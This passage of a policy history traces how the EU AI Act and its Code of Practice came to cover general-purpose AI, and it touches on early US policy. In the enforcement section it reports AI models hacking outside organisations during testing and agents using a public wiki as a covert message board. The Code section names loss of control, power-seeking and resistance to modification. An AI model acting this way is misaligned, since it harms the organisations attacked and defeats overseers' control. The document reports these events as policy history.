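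The advocates' concerns got into the law more easily than their remedies, and FLI did not get several of the things it asked for. Brakel and Uuk wanted providers to check who their customers were and outside bodies to assess every general-purpose system before its release, but the Act requires neither. They also preferred the Council's approach of not dividing general-purpose systems into classes, but the negotiators divided them.

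Those who warned of catastrophic risk clearly had access to policymakers. Uuk's author's note is a claim by an interested party, but the members' reply to the pause letter and von der Leyen's speech independently show that the warnings reached the people in charge. Others had access too. In *Europe Advances Its AI Act* (Hendrix, 2023), Luca Bertuzzi, a journalist who covered the talks, said that Stanford University researchers played a big role in persuading Parliament to regulate models as well as their applications. A Stanford centre had coined the term "foundation model" in 2021. Kutterer thinks the debate on existential risk, time pressure and the example of the DSA all probably shaped the outcome.

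The EU would almost certainly have adopted some rules for general-purpose AI even if no one had raised catastrophic risk. The Council had agreed to cover such systems before ChatGPT appeared, and AI Now's signatories, digital-rights groups and smaller firms all wanted model makers to bear more of the burden. The Act's basic documentation and copyright duties fit those demands well.

The extra tier is harder to explain that way. The DSA already offered a model with two levels, general duties for all platforms and stricter ones for the very large, defined as those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Negotiators could have copied this method, and the Commission may still consider whether a model has 10,000 registered business users. But they based the automatic presumption on computation, which tracks what a model may be able to do rather than how many people use it. Neither campaigners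 against biased hiring software nor small firms had much reason to want that measure. The people who had argued for it were worried that a powerful model could be misused or escape human control.

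## What did the innovation framing change in the EU AI Act?

In December 2023, negotiators agreed on binding duties for the most capable AI models over the objections of France, Germany and Italy. Companies had been pressing for lighter rules since 2022. Most argued that heavy regulation would slow innovation, and the European ones added that Europe would end up relying on American AI.

### OpenAI's white paper

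In June 2022, three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in Brussels. According to the official record, they were concerned that the law would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk. That September, the company sent the Commission and the Council a seven-page white paper, which Perrigo (2023) published in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* after a freedom-of-information request.

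OpenAI wrote that "by itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system" and described its own safeguards. It asked legislators to drop an amendment that would have made a system high-risk if its text or images could pass for human work. It also wanted to update models quickly for safety reasons without waiting for a new assessment, and to keep minor uses in hiring and education, such as drafting a job description, out of the high-risk category.

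Parliament's text of June 2023 left out the amendment and exempted systems that merely assist human decisions. Sarah Chander of the digital-rights network EDRi said, "They got what they asked for." Daniel Leufer of Access Now summed up the white paper as "trust us to self-regulate".

The order of events and OpenAI's access to officials both fit the claim that the company influenced the Act. But Google and Microsoft wanted much the same changes, and so did some legislators. The conservative MEP Axel Voss objected that treating every such system as high-risk would cover many harmless activities. This was a fair point, since people also use these systems for tasks like writing birthday cards. Parliament's text also placed duties on the providers of all foundation models, and OpenAI told Perrigo that it supported the new category.

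In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Congress to license the most powerful AI systems. The same month, he said OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, then withdrew the threat. His critics saw this as hypocrisy, but a more charitable reading is that he wanted strict rules for future models and light ones for the models OpenAI was selling.

### The European companies' letter

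On 30 June 2023 more than 150 executives, including the heads of Renault and Siemens, asked the EU to rethink Parliament's text. They predicted "a critical productivity gap between the two sides of the Atlantic", as Shin (2023) reported in *Over 150 top execs fear Europe will create a 'critical productivity gap'*. They compared generative AI to the internet and the silicon chip, and expected countries with the strongest language models to gain a decisive advantage.

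According to Krempl and Hahn's *Business Leaders Sound the Alarm*, the signatories accepted careful development, labels on AI-generated content and safety tests before release, but thought that industry could enforce these itself. They wanted the law to state broad principles and an expert body to adapt the details. Dragoș Tudorache, one of Parliament's negotiators, replied that "the aggressive lobby of a few" had hijacked serious companies. He said the draft asked only for transparency, but Parliament also wanted providers to reduce foreseeable risks.

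Most of the signatories' companies, such as Heineken and Deutsche Post, were more likely to use AI models than to train them. Francine Bennett of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI ethics, pointed out that rules for model makers could have saved these companies work.

Cédric O, a former French digital minister who helped organise the letter, had a more direct interest. He was a co-founding adviser to Mistral AI, a Paris start-up that launched in May 2023 and raised €105 million within four weeks.

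### Three governments change course

Mistral opened a lobbying office that summer, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (2023). The German start-up Aleph Alpha announced a $500 million funding round in November. French and German ministers hoped that these companies would give Europe its own language models. Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing, said that governments that wanted a place in "the top AI league worldwide" should regulate only how people use AI, according to Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023).

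Members of the French National Assembly debated the same question on 15 November. Le Grip (2023), in *L'harmonisation des règles concernant l'intelligence artificielle*, argued that rules for foundation models should rest on proven risks, because excessive constraints so early in the chain could stop an industry from forming. This is nearly the opposite of the catastrophic-risk argument, which holds that waiting for proof is a mistake. Manuel Bompard, of the left-wing La France insoumise, objected that Le Grip had reversed the priorities and that rights should come before flexibility for companies.

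Three days later the French, German and Italian governments circulated a joint paper, Italy, France and Germany's *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models, which would work as follows:

1. Each developer would publish a model card, a document describing the model's size, intended use, limits, bias studies and security tests.
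2. An AI governance body would help to write guidelines and could check how developers applied the cards.
3. Nobody would face penalties at first.
4. If developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules and did not correct the breaches, the EU could design penalties after studying what had gone wrong.

The three governments also opposed an earlier two-tier plan that would have bound only large, mostly American providers. According to The Decoder, they feared that exempting smaller European companies would make customers trust those companies less. They wanted light rules for all providers.

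A Parliament official told Euractiv (2023) that the paper was "a declaration of war". Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* called it a U-turn, because a compromise with graduated duties had seemed close.

The governments wrote that the Act "regulates the application of AI and not the technology as such". Microsoft had asked the Commission in March for rules focused on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology". The wording is close, but the governments could have taken the idea from the Commission, which had based its 2021 proposal on intended uses.

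### Who had the influence?

The fullest record of the lobbying is *Byte by byte*, by Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate influence. It counted 97 meetings on AI between senior Commission officials and outsiders in 2023, of which 84 were with companies and trade associations, 12 with civil society and one with researchers. Members of Parliament registered 277 meetings, two-thirds of them with industry. Meta sent governments a 134-page table with its own wording for dozens of articles. On 13 October Microsoft urged governments to cover only the most capable models, four days before the press reported that negotiators were considering a special tier for them.

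These figures are strong evidence of unequal access but weaker evidence of influence, because officials writing rules for an industry would meet with it often anyway. The companies also disagreed about the special tier, which Google asked negotiators to reject and Microsoft was willing to accept. The tier went into the law.

*The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI* (Wang, 2025), an undergraduate thesis at Peking University, attributes more influence to European start-ups than to the American giants. Wang used process tracing, reconstructing the decision step by step and checking which explanation fit each step. In this account, legislators resisted the multinationals until June 2023 and gave way only after Mistral and Aleph Alpha had won over their governments. The start-ups had private channels to ministers, seemed more credible and shared the EU's wish for technological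 independence.

That explains the autumn of 2023 well, but it explains the earlier period less well, since Parliament had already dropped the amendment that OpenAI disliked. Wang also exaggerates the final retreat by writing that the deal merely encouraged self-regulation for nearly all general-purpose models, when their providers also have binding duties.

Haziyev's (2025) master's thesis at the University of Vienna, *Negotiating the EU AI Act*, traces France's priorities to its centralised state and pursuit of strategic autonomy, and Germany's caution to its federal system and debates on ethics. This helps explain why the French government listened so readily to Mistral. Haziyev also attributes the Act's tiered design to disputes between the two countries, but by November 2023 both had signed a paper opposing tiers for foundation models. Parliament and the Spanish Council presidency did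 more to keep those tiers.

A comparison of what the lobbyists wanted with what the Act requires gives a mixed result.

| Demand | Who made it | Outcome in the 2024 Act |
|---|---|---|
| No automatic high-risk status for general-purpose AI | OpenAI, Google, Microsoft | Granted |
| No compulsory role for independent experts in testing models | Microsoft | Granted |
| Case-by-case classification of high-risk uses | Uber, among others | Largely granted, through a filter |
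| No penalties at first | France, Germany, Italy | Partly granted: fines for model providers possible only a year after their duties began |
| No duty to disclose copyrighted training material | Google, Microsoft | Refused: providers must publish a summary of training content |
| Codes of conduct instead of binding rules on models | France, Germany, Italy | Refused, but a voluntary code can help to show compliance |
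| No special tier for the strongest models | France, Germany, Italy, Google | Refused |

The filter for high-risk systems may matter most to ordinary people. The Commission's 2021 proposal applied the high-risk requirements to every system on the list of high-risk uses. The final Act lets a provider exempt a listed system by deciding that it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must document that decision, and systems that profile people cannot be exempted. Parliament's lawyers had warned that an earlier version left producers wide room to decide for themselves, and more than 100 civil-society organisations called it a loophole.

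Developers of open-source models also got lighter duties. Those who publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, under a free licence do not have to write technical documentation for regulators or for firms that build on the model. They must still respect copyright and publish the summary of training content. The exemption does not apply to models that carry systemic risk. It helped Mistral because the company had released its first models openly, but it also helped Meta and many university researchers.

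Aida Ponce Del Castillo, a trade-union researcher, called the deal "a deregulatory regulation" in Social Europe's *The AI Act*. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) wrote that the law "largely exempted" general-purpose AI. These judgements depend on the baseline, because the final rules for models were weaker than those in Parliament's text of June 2023, but the Commission's proposal had none.

Later events weakened the argument for European champions. In February 2024, about eleven weeks after the deal, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which also took a small stake. Aleph Alpha moved away from training large general models later that year, before any of the Act's duties for such models applied.

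### Draghi and the Paris summit

In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, published *The Future of European Competitiveness*, a report that von der Leyen had requested. He estimated that the EU needed at least €750 billion in additional investment a year. He also counted about 100 technology-focused EU laws and criticised the AI Act's compute threshold because some leading models already exceeded it.

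Draghi was the most respectable advocate of the innovation framing. He blamed regulation, but also scarce capital, expensive energy and a divided market. The AI Act could not have caused the gap he described, since it had been in force for less than six weeks and none of its duties applied yet. At most, it could widen the gap later. A year later, he called for pausing the Act's high-risk stage until its drawbacks were clearer.

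The change of mood was obvious at the Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025. In November 2023 Le Grip had described it as the next edition of Britain's AI safety summit, but France named it the AI Action Summit. Trustworthy AI and global governance were still among its five themes, along with work, innovation and the public interest, according to a record of the Assemblée nationale.

Macron announced €109 billion of mostly private investment in French AI and promised to build data centres as quickly as France had rebuilt Notre-Dame. He said Europe had to get back in step with the rest of the world. Von der Leyen, who had read the extinction statement to Parliament 17 months earlier, announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI. She defended the AI Act as one set of rules in place of 27, but promised to cut red tape. Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as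 it was taking off, and complained about the cost of the EU's privacy and platform laws to American companies. About 60 countries signed the closing declaration, but the United States and Britain refused.

That week the Commission also announced it would withdraw a proposed law to help people harmed by AI sue for damages, saying it foresaw no agreement. It had planned the withdrawal before Vance spoke, so his speech cannot have caused it.

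### The Digital Omnibus

In the summer of 2025, dozens of European start-ups asked the EU to pause enforcement of the Act. A separate group with members from Mistral, Mercedes-Benz and Siemens Energy published an appeal for a two-year delay, BeBeez reported. They argued that companies would rely on technical standards to show that high-risk systems complied, and that the European standards bodies were running late.

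On 19 November the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, under which the high-risk duties would begin once the standards were ready, or on fixed dates at the latest. Officials needed to do something because the standards were late, but delay was not their only option, since the Act also let the Commission write the missing specifications itself. The innovation framing made delay the more attractive choice.

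Civil-society groups answered that people would lose protection because of a problem that companies and officials had failed to solve. In spring 2026, 35 organisations and researchers also complained that the Commission had still not set up the Advisory Forum, the Act's formal channel for civil society. The debate on the Omnibus had instead taken place in "Reality Checks" with a small group, mostly from industry, according to Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*. Lobbying budgets were also unequal. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than €35 million on lobbying over EU technology rules in 2025, according to SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance*.

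Talks broke down in late April over industrial AI. The centre-right in Parliament, backed by Germany, wanted machinery and medical devices to follow their own safety laws instead of the AI Act. Chancellor Friedrich Merz's party called the EU rules a "corset" on industrial AI. His coalition partners, the Social Democrats, defended the Act partly on grounds of competitiveness, writing to their European colleagues that the change would create gaps in protection and help foreign companies more than European ones.

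Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 7 May after nine hours of talks, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems.

| Part of the AI Act | Effect of the Omnibus |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software for hiring, credit or policing | Duties delayed from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 |
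| High-risk AI in regulated products | Duties delayed from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 |
| Compliance work for smaller firms | Relief, including for companies slightly too large to count as small or medium-sized |
| Sensitive personal data | More scope to use it to detect bias |
| Banned uses | Two bans added: intimate images made without consent, and child sexual abuse material |
| The Commission's AI Office | Greater enforcement powers |
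| Transparency duties for chatbots and deepfakes | Still due from August 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | Not postponed |

The dates come from NetLaw's *The EU's AI Act is already changing* and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists the changes to data use and enforcement. The Omnibus's final title indicates that it also amends the EU's laws on machinery and civil aviation, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The title doesn't mention the medical-device law, which suggests that Merz's party got only part of what it wanted on industrial AI.

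The delay leaves the text of most high-risk duties in place, and National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies not to treat it as a broad pause. But for someone rejected by hiring software in 2027, the delay differs little from a pause, because the software's maker does not have to meet the Act's requirements on training data, logs and human oversight until December of that year.

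The new bans had little to do with innovation. Legislators added them to the Omnibus, an amendment already under negotiation, after people used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised images of women and children around the turn of the year. The Omnibus weakened protection mainly for people subject to automated decisions and strengthened it for victims of fake images.

### Preparing for general AI

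Some European advocates of light rules now base their case on the prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Bitkom, a German industry association that signed the 2023 letter, called on the German government in July 2026 to make preparing for AGI a national priority.

Bitkom relied on four kinds of evidence: a large survey of AI researchers, statements by leading figures, forecasting platforms, and trends in computing and software. The survey put the chance of AGI at 50% by the 2040s, and forecasters on Metaculus expected it around early 2033. The longest programming task that AI can complete alone has doubled in length about every three months since 2024. Bitkom admitted that each source has weaknesses, including the self-interest of company executives.

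In June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two strongest models, and Anthropic shut both down at short notice. The French deputy Albertini, in *Intelligence artificielle française et européenne*, told the National Assembly that tools used all over Europe had become unavailable overnight. The shutdown illustrates the strongest form of the innovation argument, which is that a country without its own AI may lose access to the technology and has little say over how others build it.

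Bitkom listed the dangers that worry advocates of the catastrophic-risk framing, including weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. Its remedies were mostly different:

- simpler planning rules for data centres
- better conditions for venture capital
- easier access to data, including looser privacy rules
- more public spending on AI, which Bitkom put at just over €1 billion of Germany's €555 billion budget for 2027
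- more training and recruitment of skilled people
- more expertise inside government, including a German AI safety institute with €100 million to start and €75 million a year

Only the last item deals directly with the dangers, and Bitkom did not ask for new duties on developers. A German company could lose control of a powerful model as easily as an American one. But a government must be able to test advanced models to enforce rules on them, so the institute would be useful whichever framing prevails.

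Bitkom added that its proposals would be worth adopting even if progress slowed and AGI came much later. That makes them easier to defend, but it also suggests that the forecast made them seem urgent and that Bitkom would have asked for most of them without it.

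## How did the EU turn “systemic risk” into a list of named risks?

The Digital Omnibus did not postpone the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. Since August 2025, providers of the most capable models have had to assess and reduce systemic risks. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk only in general terms, and no article lists the specific risks. Recital 110 gives non-binding examples that range from weapons to bias.

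Legislators left the list to the Code of Practice, which under Article 56 should identify "the type and nature of the systemic risks at Union level". No company can test a model for every conceivable large-scale harm, so whoever wrote the Code would largely decide what "systemic risk" meant.

### The drafters and what a signature does

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs. It chose them for expertise, independence and a mix of genders and countries, according to the Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (December 2024). Nine of the 13 worked on systemic risk.

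Several of the nine had already argued for rules on the most advanced models. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the group on technical safeguards, had signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement. Markus Anderljung, a vice-chair, was the lead author of the 2023 paper on "frontier" models that suggested a compute threshold. Marietje Schaake, who chaired the group on governance, was by contrast a former member of the European Parliament. Advocates of the catastrophic-risk framing had only lobbied the Act's negotiators, but some of them helped write the Code.

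The chairs were to discuss the first draft with nearly 1,000 stakeholders and with national officials, according to *First Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*. The AI Office's opening consultation drew 427 submissions, the first draft 354 and the second 336. The companies that build the models had their own workshops with the chairs, in addition to the working groups open to everyone.

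Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies must meet the Act's requirements whether or not they sign. The Commission and the AI Board, where the member states sit, have confirmed that companies can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act. A company that does not sign must show compliance in some other way, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines.

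### From six risks to four

The first draft, in November 2024, listed six systemic risks, according to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper. In December the drafters cut the list to five by merging automated AI research into a broader item on human oversight, and in March 2025 they cut it to four.

| Risk | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 (final) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm | Named | Named, for weapons attacks | Named, with accidents added | Named |
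| Cyber offence | Named | Named | Named | Named |
| Loss of control | Named | Named, as "loss of human oversight" | Named | Named |
| Automated AI research | Named | Part of loss of oversight | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control |
| Manipulation | Named | Named, with election interference as an example | Named, with a focus on people's individual decisions | Named, with a focus on large populations and powerful decision-makers |
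| Large-scale discrimination | Named | Named, if illegal | Not named | An example to consider |

For each of the four risks on the final list, a signatory must write scenarios of how the harm could happen, test the model, estimate the risk and compare that estimate with limits the company set beforehand. If the risk is too high, the company must add safeguards and repeat the process. It must do all this before it puts the model on the market, and it must report the results to the AI Office.

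The wording on loss of control became much more precise in the final text. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes it as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This is close in meaning to "corrigibility", the term that negotiators had dropped from Parliament's text. The Code's list of causes includes power-seeking and resistance to goal modification, which are standard terms among researchers who fear losing control of AI. The Commission's expert group had largely dropped a similar concern in 2019.

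The wording and the drafters' backgrounds both suggest that the catastrophic-risk framing influenced the list, but a different group would probably have named some of the same risks. In the December draft, the drafters explained that they looked for risks that major international documents already recognised, including the G7 code from which legislators had borrowed for recital 110. They also asked whether a provider could assess the risk and whether anyone had shown how. Weapons and hacking easily meet all three criteria. Loss of control also had international recognition but much less established testing, so its inclusion owes more to who the drafters were.

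Of the four risks, harmful manipulation is closest to the humanist framing. The drafters defined it as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. People who worry about human authorship share this concern, because a person deceived by a machine is no longer fully the author of their choice.

### The dispute over discrimination

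Rights groups had expected discrimination to stay on the list. In March 2025 a coalition of them wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, objecting that the new draft had made several risks optional, including threats to fundamental rights, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. The Center for Democracy & Technology published the letter as *Civil society’s urgent warning* (2025).

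Seven members of Parliament who had helped negotiate the Act also complained to Virkkunen, according to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. In the *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), they wrote that making the assessment of such risks voluntary "was never the intention of the trilogue agreement" and called the change undemocratic.

The argument was about the phrase in Article 3(65) that ties systemic risk to "high-impact capabilities", which seems to leave out biases that weaker models also have. The chairs and vice-chairs called this link the core of the definition in a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's copy of the final *Safety & Security Chapter*. They also wrote the Code for only 5 to 15 companies, and they admitted to "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints.

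CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) objected that this reading excluded risks that legislators had mentioned in recital 110, such as bias and harm to privacy. A writer for Tech Policy Press argued that these harms were already happening, unlike "theoretical or long-term existential risks", and that the drafters had given in to corporate pressure.

The drafters had the better case on the text alone, because an article outweighs a recital. But they applied their reading inconsistently, keeping manipulation on the list even though weak models can also write manipulative messages. The December tests also favoured including discrimination, since researchers had measured bias in language models for years before anyone tried to measure loss of control.

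The charge of corporate pressure is harder to assess. Companies wanted a short list and had their own meetings with the chairs. But people who care most about extreme risks also had a reason to want one, because a company that has to check twenty risks will spend less effort on each. The two groups wanted a narrow Code for different reasons, and the advocates of present-day rights lost out.

The drafters partly met the objections in the final version. Signatories must now draw up their own list of further risks, taking into account non-discrimination, privacy, democratic processes and several other examples. Analysts at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, took this to mean that companies are expected to look for risks to fundamental rights. WITNESS, a human-rights group, called the result "more balanced" but still thought the drafters had put private interests first.

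The concession is weaker than it looks, because the company decides whether a further risk counts. It can consider discrimination, conclude that the problem is not specific to advanced models and stop there. In July 2025, a defender of the Code could reasonably reply that the Act's high-risk rules already dealt with biased hiring and lending software, but the Digital Omnibus has since delayed those rules.

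The case of intimate images confirmed the rights groups' warning. xAI had signed the safety chapter, which lists such images among the examples to consider, but that did not prevent the Grok scandal that led to the ban in the Omnibus.

### Who signed

Meta refused to sign the Code. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said it created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025). About 26 companies were among the first to sign, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* now lists 21 full signatories, including Anthropic. TechInformed found no Chinese companies on the list in August 2025.

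xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and called the rest "overreach". The parts it rejected concern transparency and copyright, so the company accepted tests for weapons and loss of control more readily than rules about its training data. Microsoft had taken a similar position in 2023.

The innovation framing made companies' duties less burdensome without taking any of the most serious dangers off the list. Between December and March the drafters removed the numerical performance indicators, such as the percentage of risks for which a company had set an unacceptable level. They also narrowed a duty to publish safety documents, which now applies only where publication is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

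### Enforcement since August 2026

For a year the AI Office could only talk to companies about their duties. On 2 August 2026 it gained the power to enforce them, which Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, sets out article by article:

- **Article 91:** demand documents and information.
- **Article 92:** evaluate a model and demand access to it.
- **Article 93:** order a company to reduce risks, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU.
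- **Article 101:** impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Office can also fine a company for a misleading answer. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, it can start an evaluation when a company's answers are inadequate or when the Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts, issues a formal alert. The Commission has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser and opened a whistleblower channel, which the Code's chairs had requested.

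The Office still has fewer staff than the chairs wanted. They had asked for 100 people on AI safety and 200 for the Act as a whole. According to Agence Europe, the Office had 140 staff earlier in 2026, 40 of whom worked on safety. The Commission then announced 38 more, according to *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026).

The Office's new powers took effect during a crisis. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked another company, and Anthropic then reported that its models had broken into three outside organisations during testing. The Commission first talked with both companies. On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received questions about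 safety and security or about copyright and transparency. Virkkunen said the Office had left out some developers because it was already in close contact with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

The Commission's tone hardened in September, after OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said, "It is high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

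By October OpenAI and Anthropic had also received requests, because the Office found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) quotes Virkkunen as saying that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". She was talking about models that had hacked other organisations, though an advocate of human authorship could have used the same words. By early December the Commission had not announced any fines or recalls.

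Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and a model that escapes from a test may not be on the market. But recital 114 and the Code both describe risk management over a model's whole life, including its development, and the exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions. A test in which a model hacks a real company seems to fit that description much better than a laboratory test does. No court has ruled on this, and legislators, who worried mainly about products, did not settle it.

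The Commission has also changed how it describes the list. When enforcement began, its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) listed "threats to fundamental rights" alongside the four named risks. The AI Office had already noted in the December 2024 draft that guidelines might be a better place for the list, since systemic risk must mean the same thing for every provider, whether or not it signs the code. If officials follow the 2026 wording, rights advocates could regain through enforcement some of what they lost in the drafting.

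The public calls that summer to pace frontier development went further than anything the Commission proposed. In their replies to the incidents, Regnier and Virkkunen demanded compliance from individual companies and did not propose a general slowdown. The Code does require signatories to estimate when their models will reach the next level of risk, and to describe whether governments or other outsiders have any influence on the decision to continue development, but a company may answer that they have none. The AI Office can keep a finished model out of the EU, but if the company never offers the model there, the Office has little power over how fast the company trains the next one.

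## How did the framings compete in US policy up to January 2025?

The Obama administration considered the danger of losing control of AI and decided that this danger should not drive policy, seven years before EU negotiators mentioned loss of control in a recital. Officials explained why in the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2016 after five public workshops and 161 written responses from the public.

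The officials described a future in which machines outgrow human understanding and people are "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst". They concluded that such concerns "should have little impact on current policy" because the government should do almost the same things whether or not the fears were justified. It should deal with present problems of security, privacy and safety, and fund research on longer-term ones.

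That argument was reasonable in 2016, when nobody knew how to build such machines and research was the obvious thing to fund. It fails when a precaution imposes burdens that only the long-term danger could justify, such as the licence requirement for training large models that senators were discussing by 2023.

The officials' argument also depended on a forecast. In the covering letter, two of Obama's advisers called it very unlikely that machines would match people's general intelligence within 20 years. The council's staff cited a survey in which half of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of it by 2040, a view that is hard to reconcile with calling it very unlikely by 2036. Researchers had told the White House which milestones would suggest that general AI was approaching. One was a single method that works on many kinds of problem, which large language models achieved within about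 seven years.

The public responses already contained most of the later debate. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) reprinted a selection. The US Chamber of Commerce answered that AI "operates within the parameters that humans permit". The Niskanen Center, a think tank, thought doomsday scenarios belonged in science fiction and high-school debate clubs. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's institute at Oxford wanted research on systems that do not resist interruption. The main association of AI researchers was sceptical about superintelligence, but it came closer to requesting regulation than Bostrom's institute did, because it suggested that the government consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings.

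MIRI called the White House report "very promising" even though officials had rejected MIRI's main worry as a basis for policy, because in 2016 it mostly wanted research, which the officials had recommended. Hibbard (2016), in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, objected to the comparison of AI with mobile computing and suspected that officials had understated AI's importance to avoid alarming the public.

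Cath, Wachter and colleagues (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and the ‘Good Society’*, compared the American report with Mady Delvaux's draft for the European Parliament and a British report. They found that the American approach centered on innovation. The Americans expected AI to help the economy and growth to help society, and they planned to fit AI mostly into existing rules for products such as cars and aircraft. Delvaux's committee, by contrast, wanted a new European agency for robotics. But the committee focused mainly on robots and left accountability and transparency out of its guiding principles. The Americans discussed both, so they were arguably ahead on opaque software decisions.

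### Leadership and China

President Trump's first administration kept the light approach to regulation and was more open about rivalry. It initially declined to write a national plan, then changed course in February 2019 with an executive order, the American AI Initiative (Roberts, Cowls and colleagues, 2021, *Achieving a ‘Good AI Society’*). The order directed officials to promote breakthroughs, reduce barriers to testing and using AI, train workers, protect civil liberties and "American values", and open foreign markets while guarding American technology from competitors. In November 2020 the White House advised agencies to avoid regulatory overreach when writing AI rules, but also told them to make sure that AI did not discriminate illegally.

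Congress had meanwhile created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence through a defence bill. The commission was chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. In March 2021 it warned that the United States was unprepared to compete in AI and that China could overtake it within a decade. It wanted annual federal spending on non-defence AI research to reach $32 billion by 2026, and American chipmaking to stay at least two generations ahead of China's. It also wrote of using AI to "defend free people and free societies". This made its case appealing to people who cared mainly about rights, since a Chinese lead could spread Chinese methods of surveillance.

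The competition argument produced laws and binding rules. Congress enacted the National AI Initiative Act on 1 January 2021 to coordinate research, training and expert advice, but the act placed no general duties on AI companies. In 2022 Congress set aside about $52 billion for the chip industry, and that October the Commerce Department began requiring licences for sales of the most advanced AI chips to China.

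The chip controls were strict regulation, since they stopped American companies from selling products that their customers wanted. Roberts and colleagues had already noted that US policy was hands-off at home and hands-on abroad. They doubted that earlier export controls would secure a lasting American lead, because the controls might speed up China's efforts to make its own chips.

Roberts and colleagues judged the EU's approach ethically superior because it put citizens before national competitiveness. But they compared American practice with a European draft, and most of that draft's high-risk duties still do not apply. Luciano Floridi, who had served on the Commission's expert group, co-wrote both this comparison and the 2017 one, so the two are not independent.

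### Rights without a statute

American legislators who worried about biased software focused on the decisions it was used to make. Three Democrats, Ron Wyden, Cory Booker and Yvette Clarke, introduced an Algorithmic Accountability Act in 2019 and a longer version in February 2022. The 2022 bill would have required large companies to assess any automated system used for critical decisions, such as those about jobs, education or credit, before and after deploying it. Companies would also have had to describe how they made these decisions before adopting the system, which matters because a biased program may still be fairer than the manager it replaces.

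Mökander, Juneja and colleagues (2022), in *US Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022 vs. The EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, preferred parts of the bill to the Commission's proposal. The bill would have regulated decisions, so its sponsors avoided the question of what counts as AI. But it left out government agencies, including local ones that use software to help choose which families to investigate for child neglect. A company could also have stopped collecting data on race or sex, leaving it nothing to analyse. The sponsors also did not say which kind of fairness they meant, although the common mathematical definitions conflict in all but trivial cases.

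Mökander and colleagues expected the bill to fail, and it did. They noted that Congress had passed only two federal technology laws in 25 years. Public support for more regulation of large technology companies had fallen from 56% to 44% in about a year. Republicans also complained about discrimination against conservatives on social media, while Democrats complained about misinformation.

Roberts and colleagues found one hopeful sign in existing law. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission, the main consumer-protection agency, warned in a blog post that its ban on unfair practices covered racially biased algorithms.

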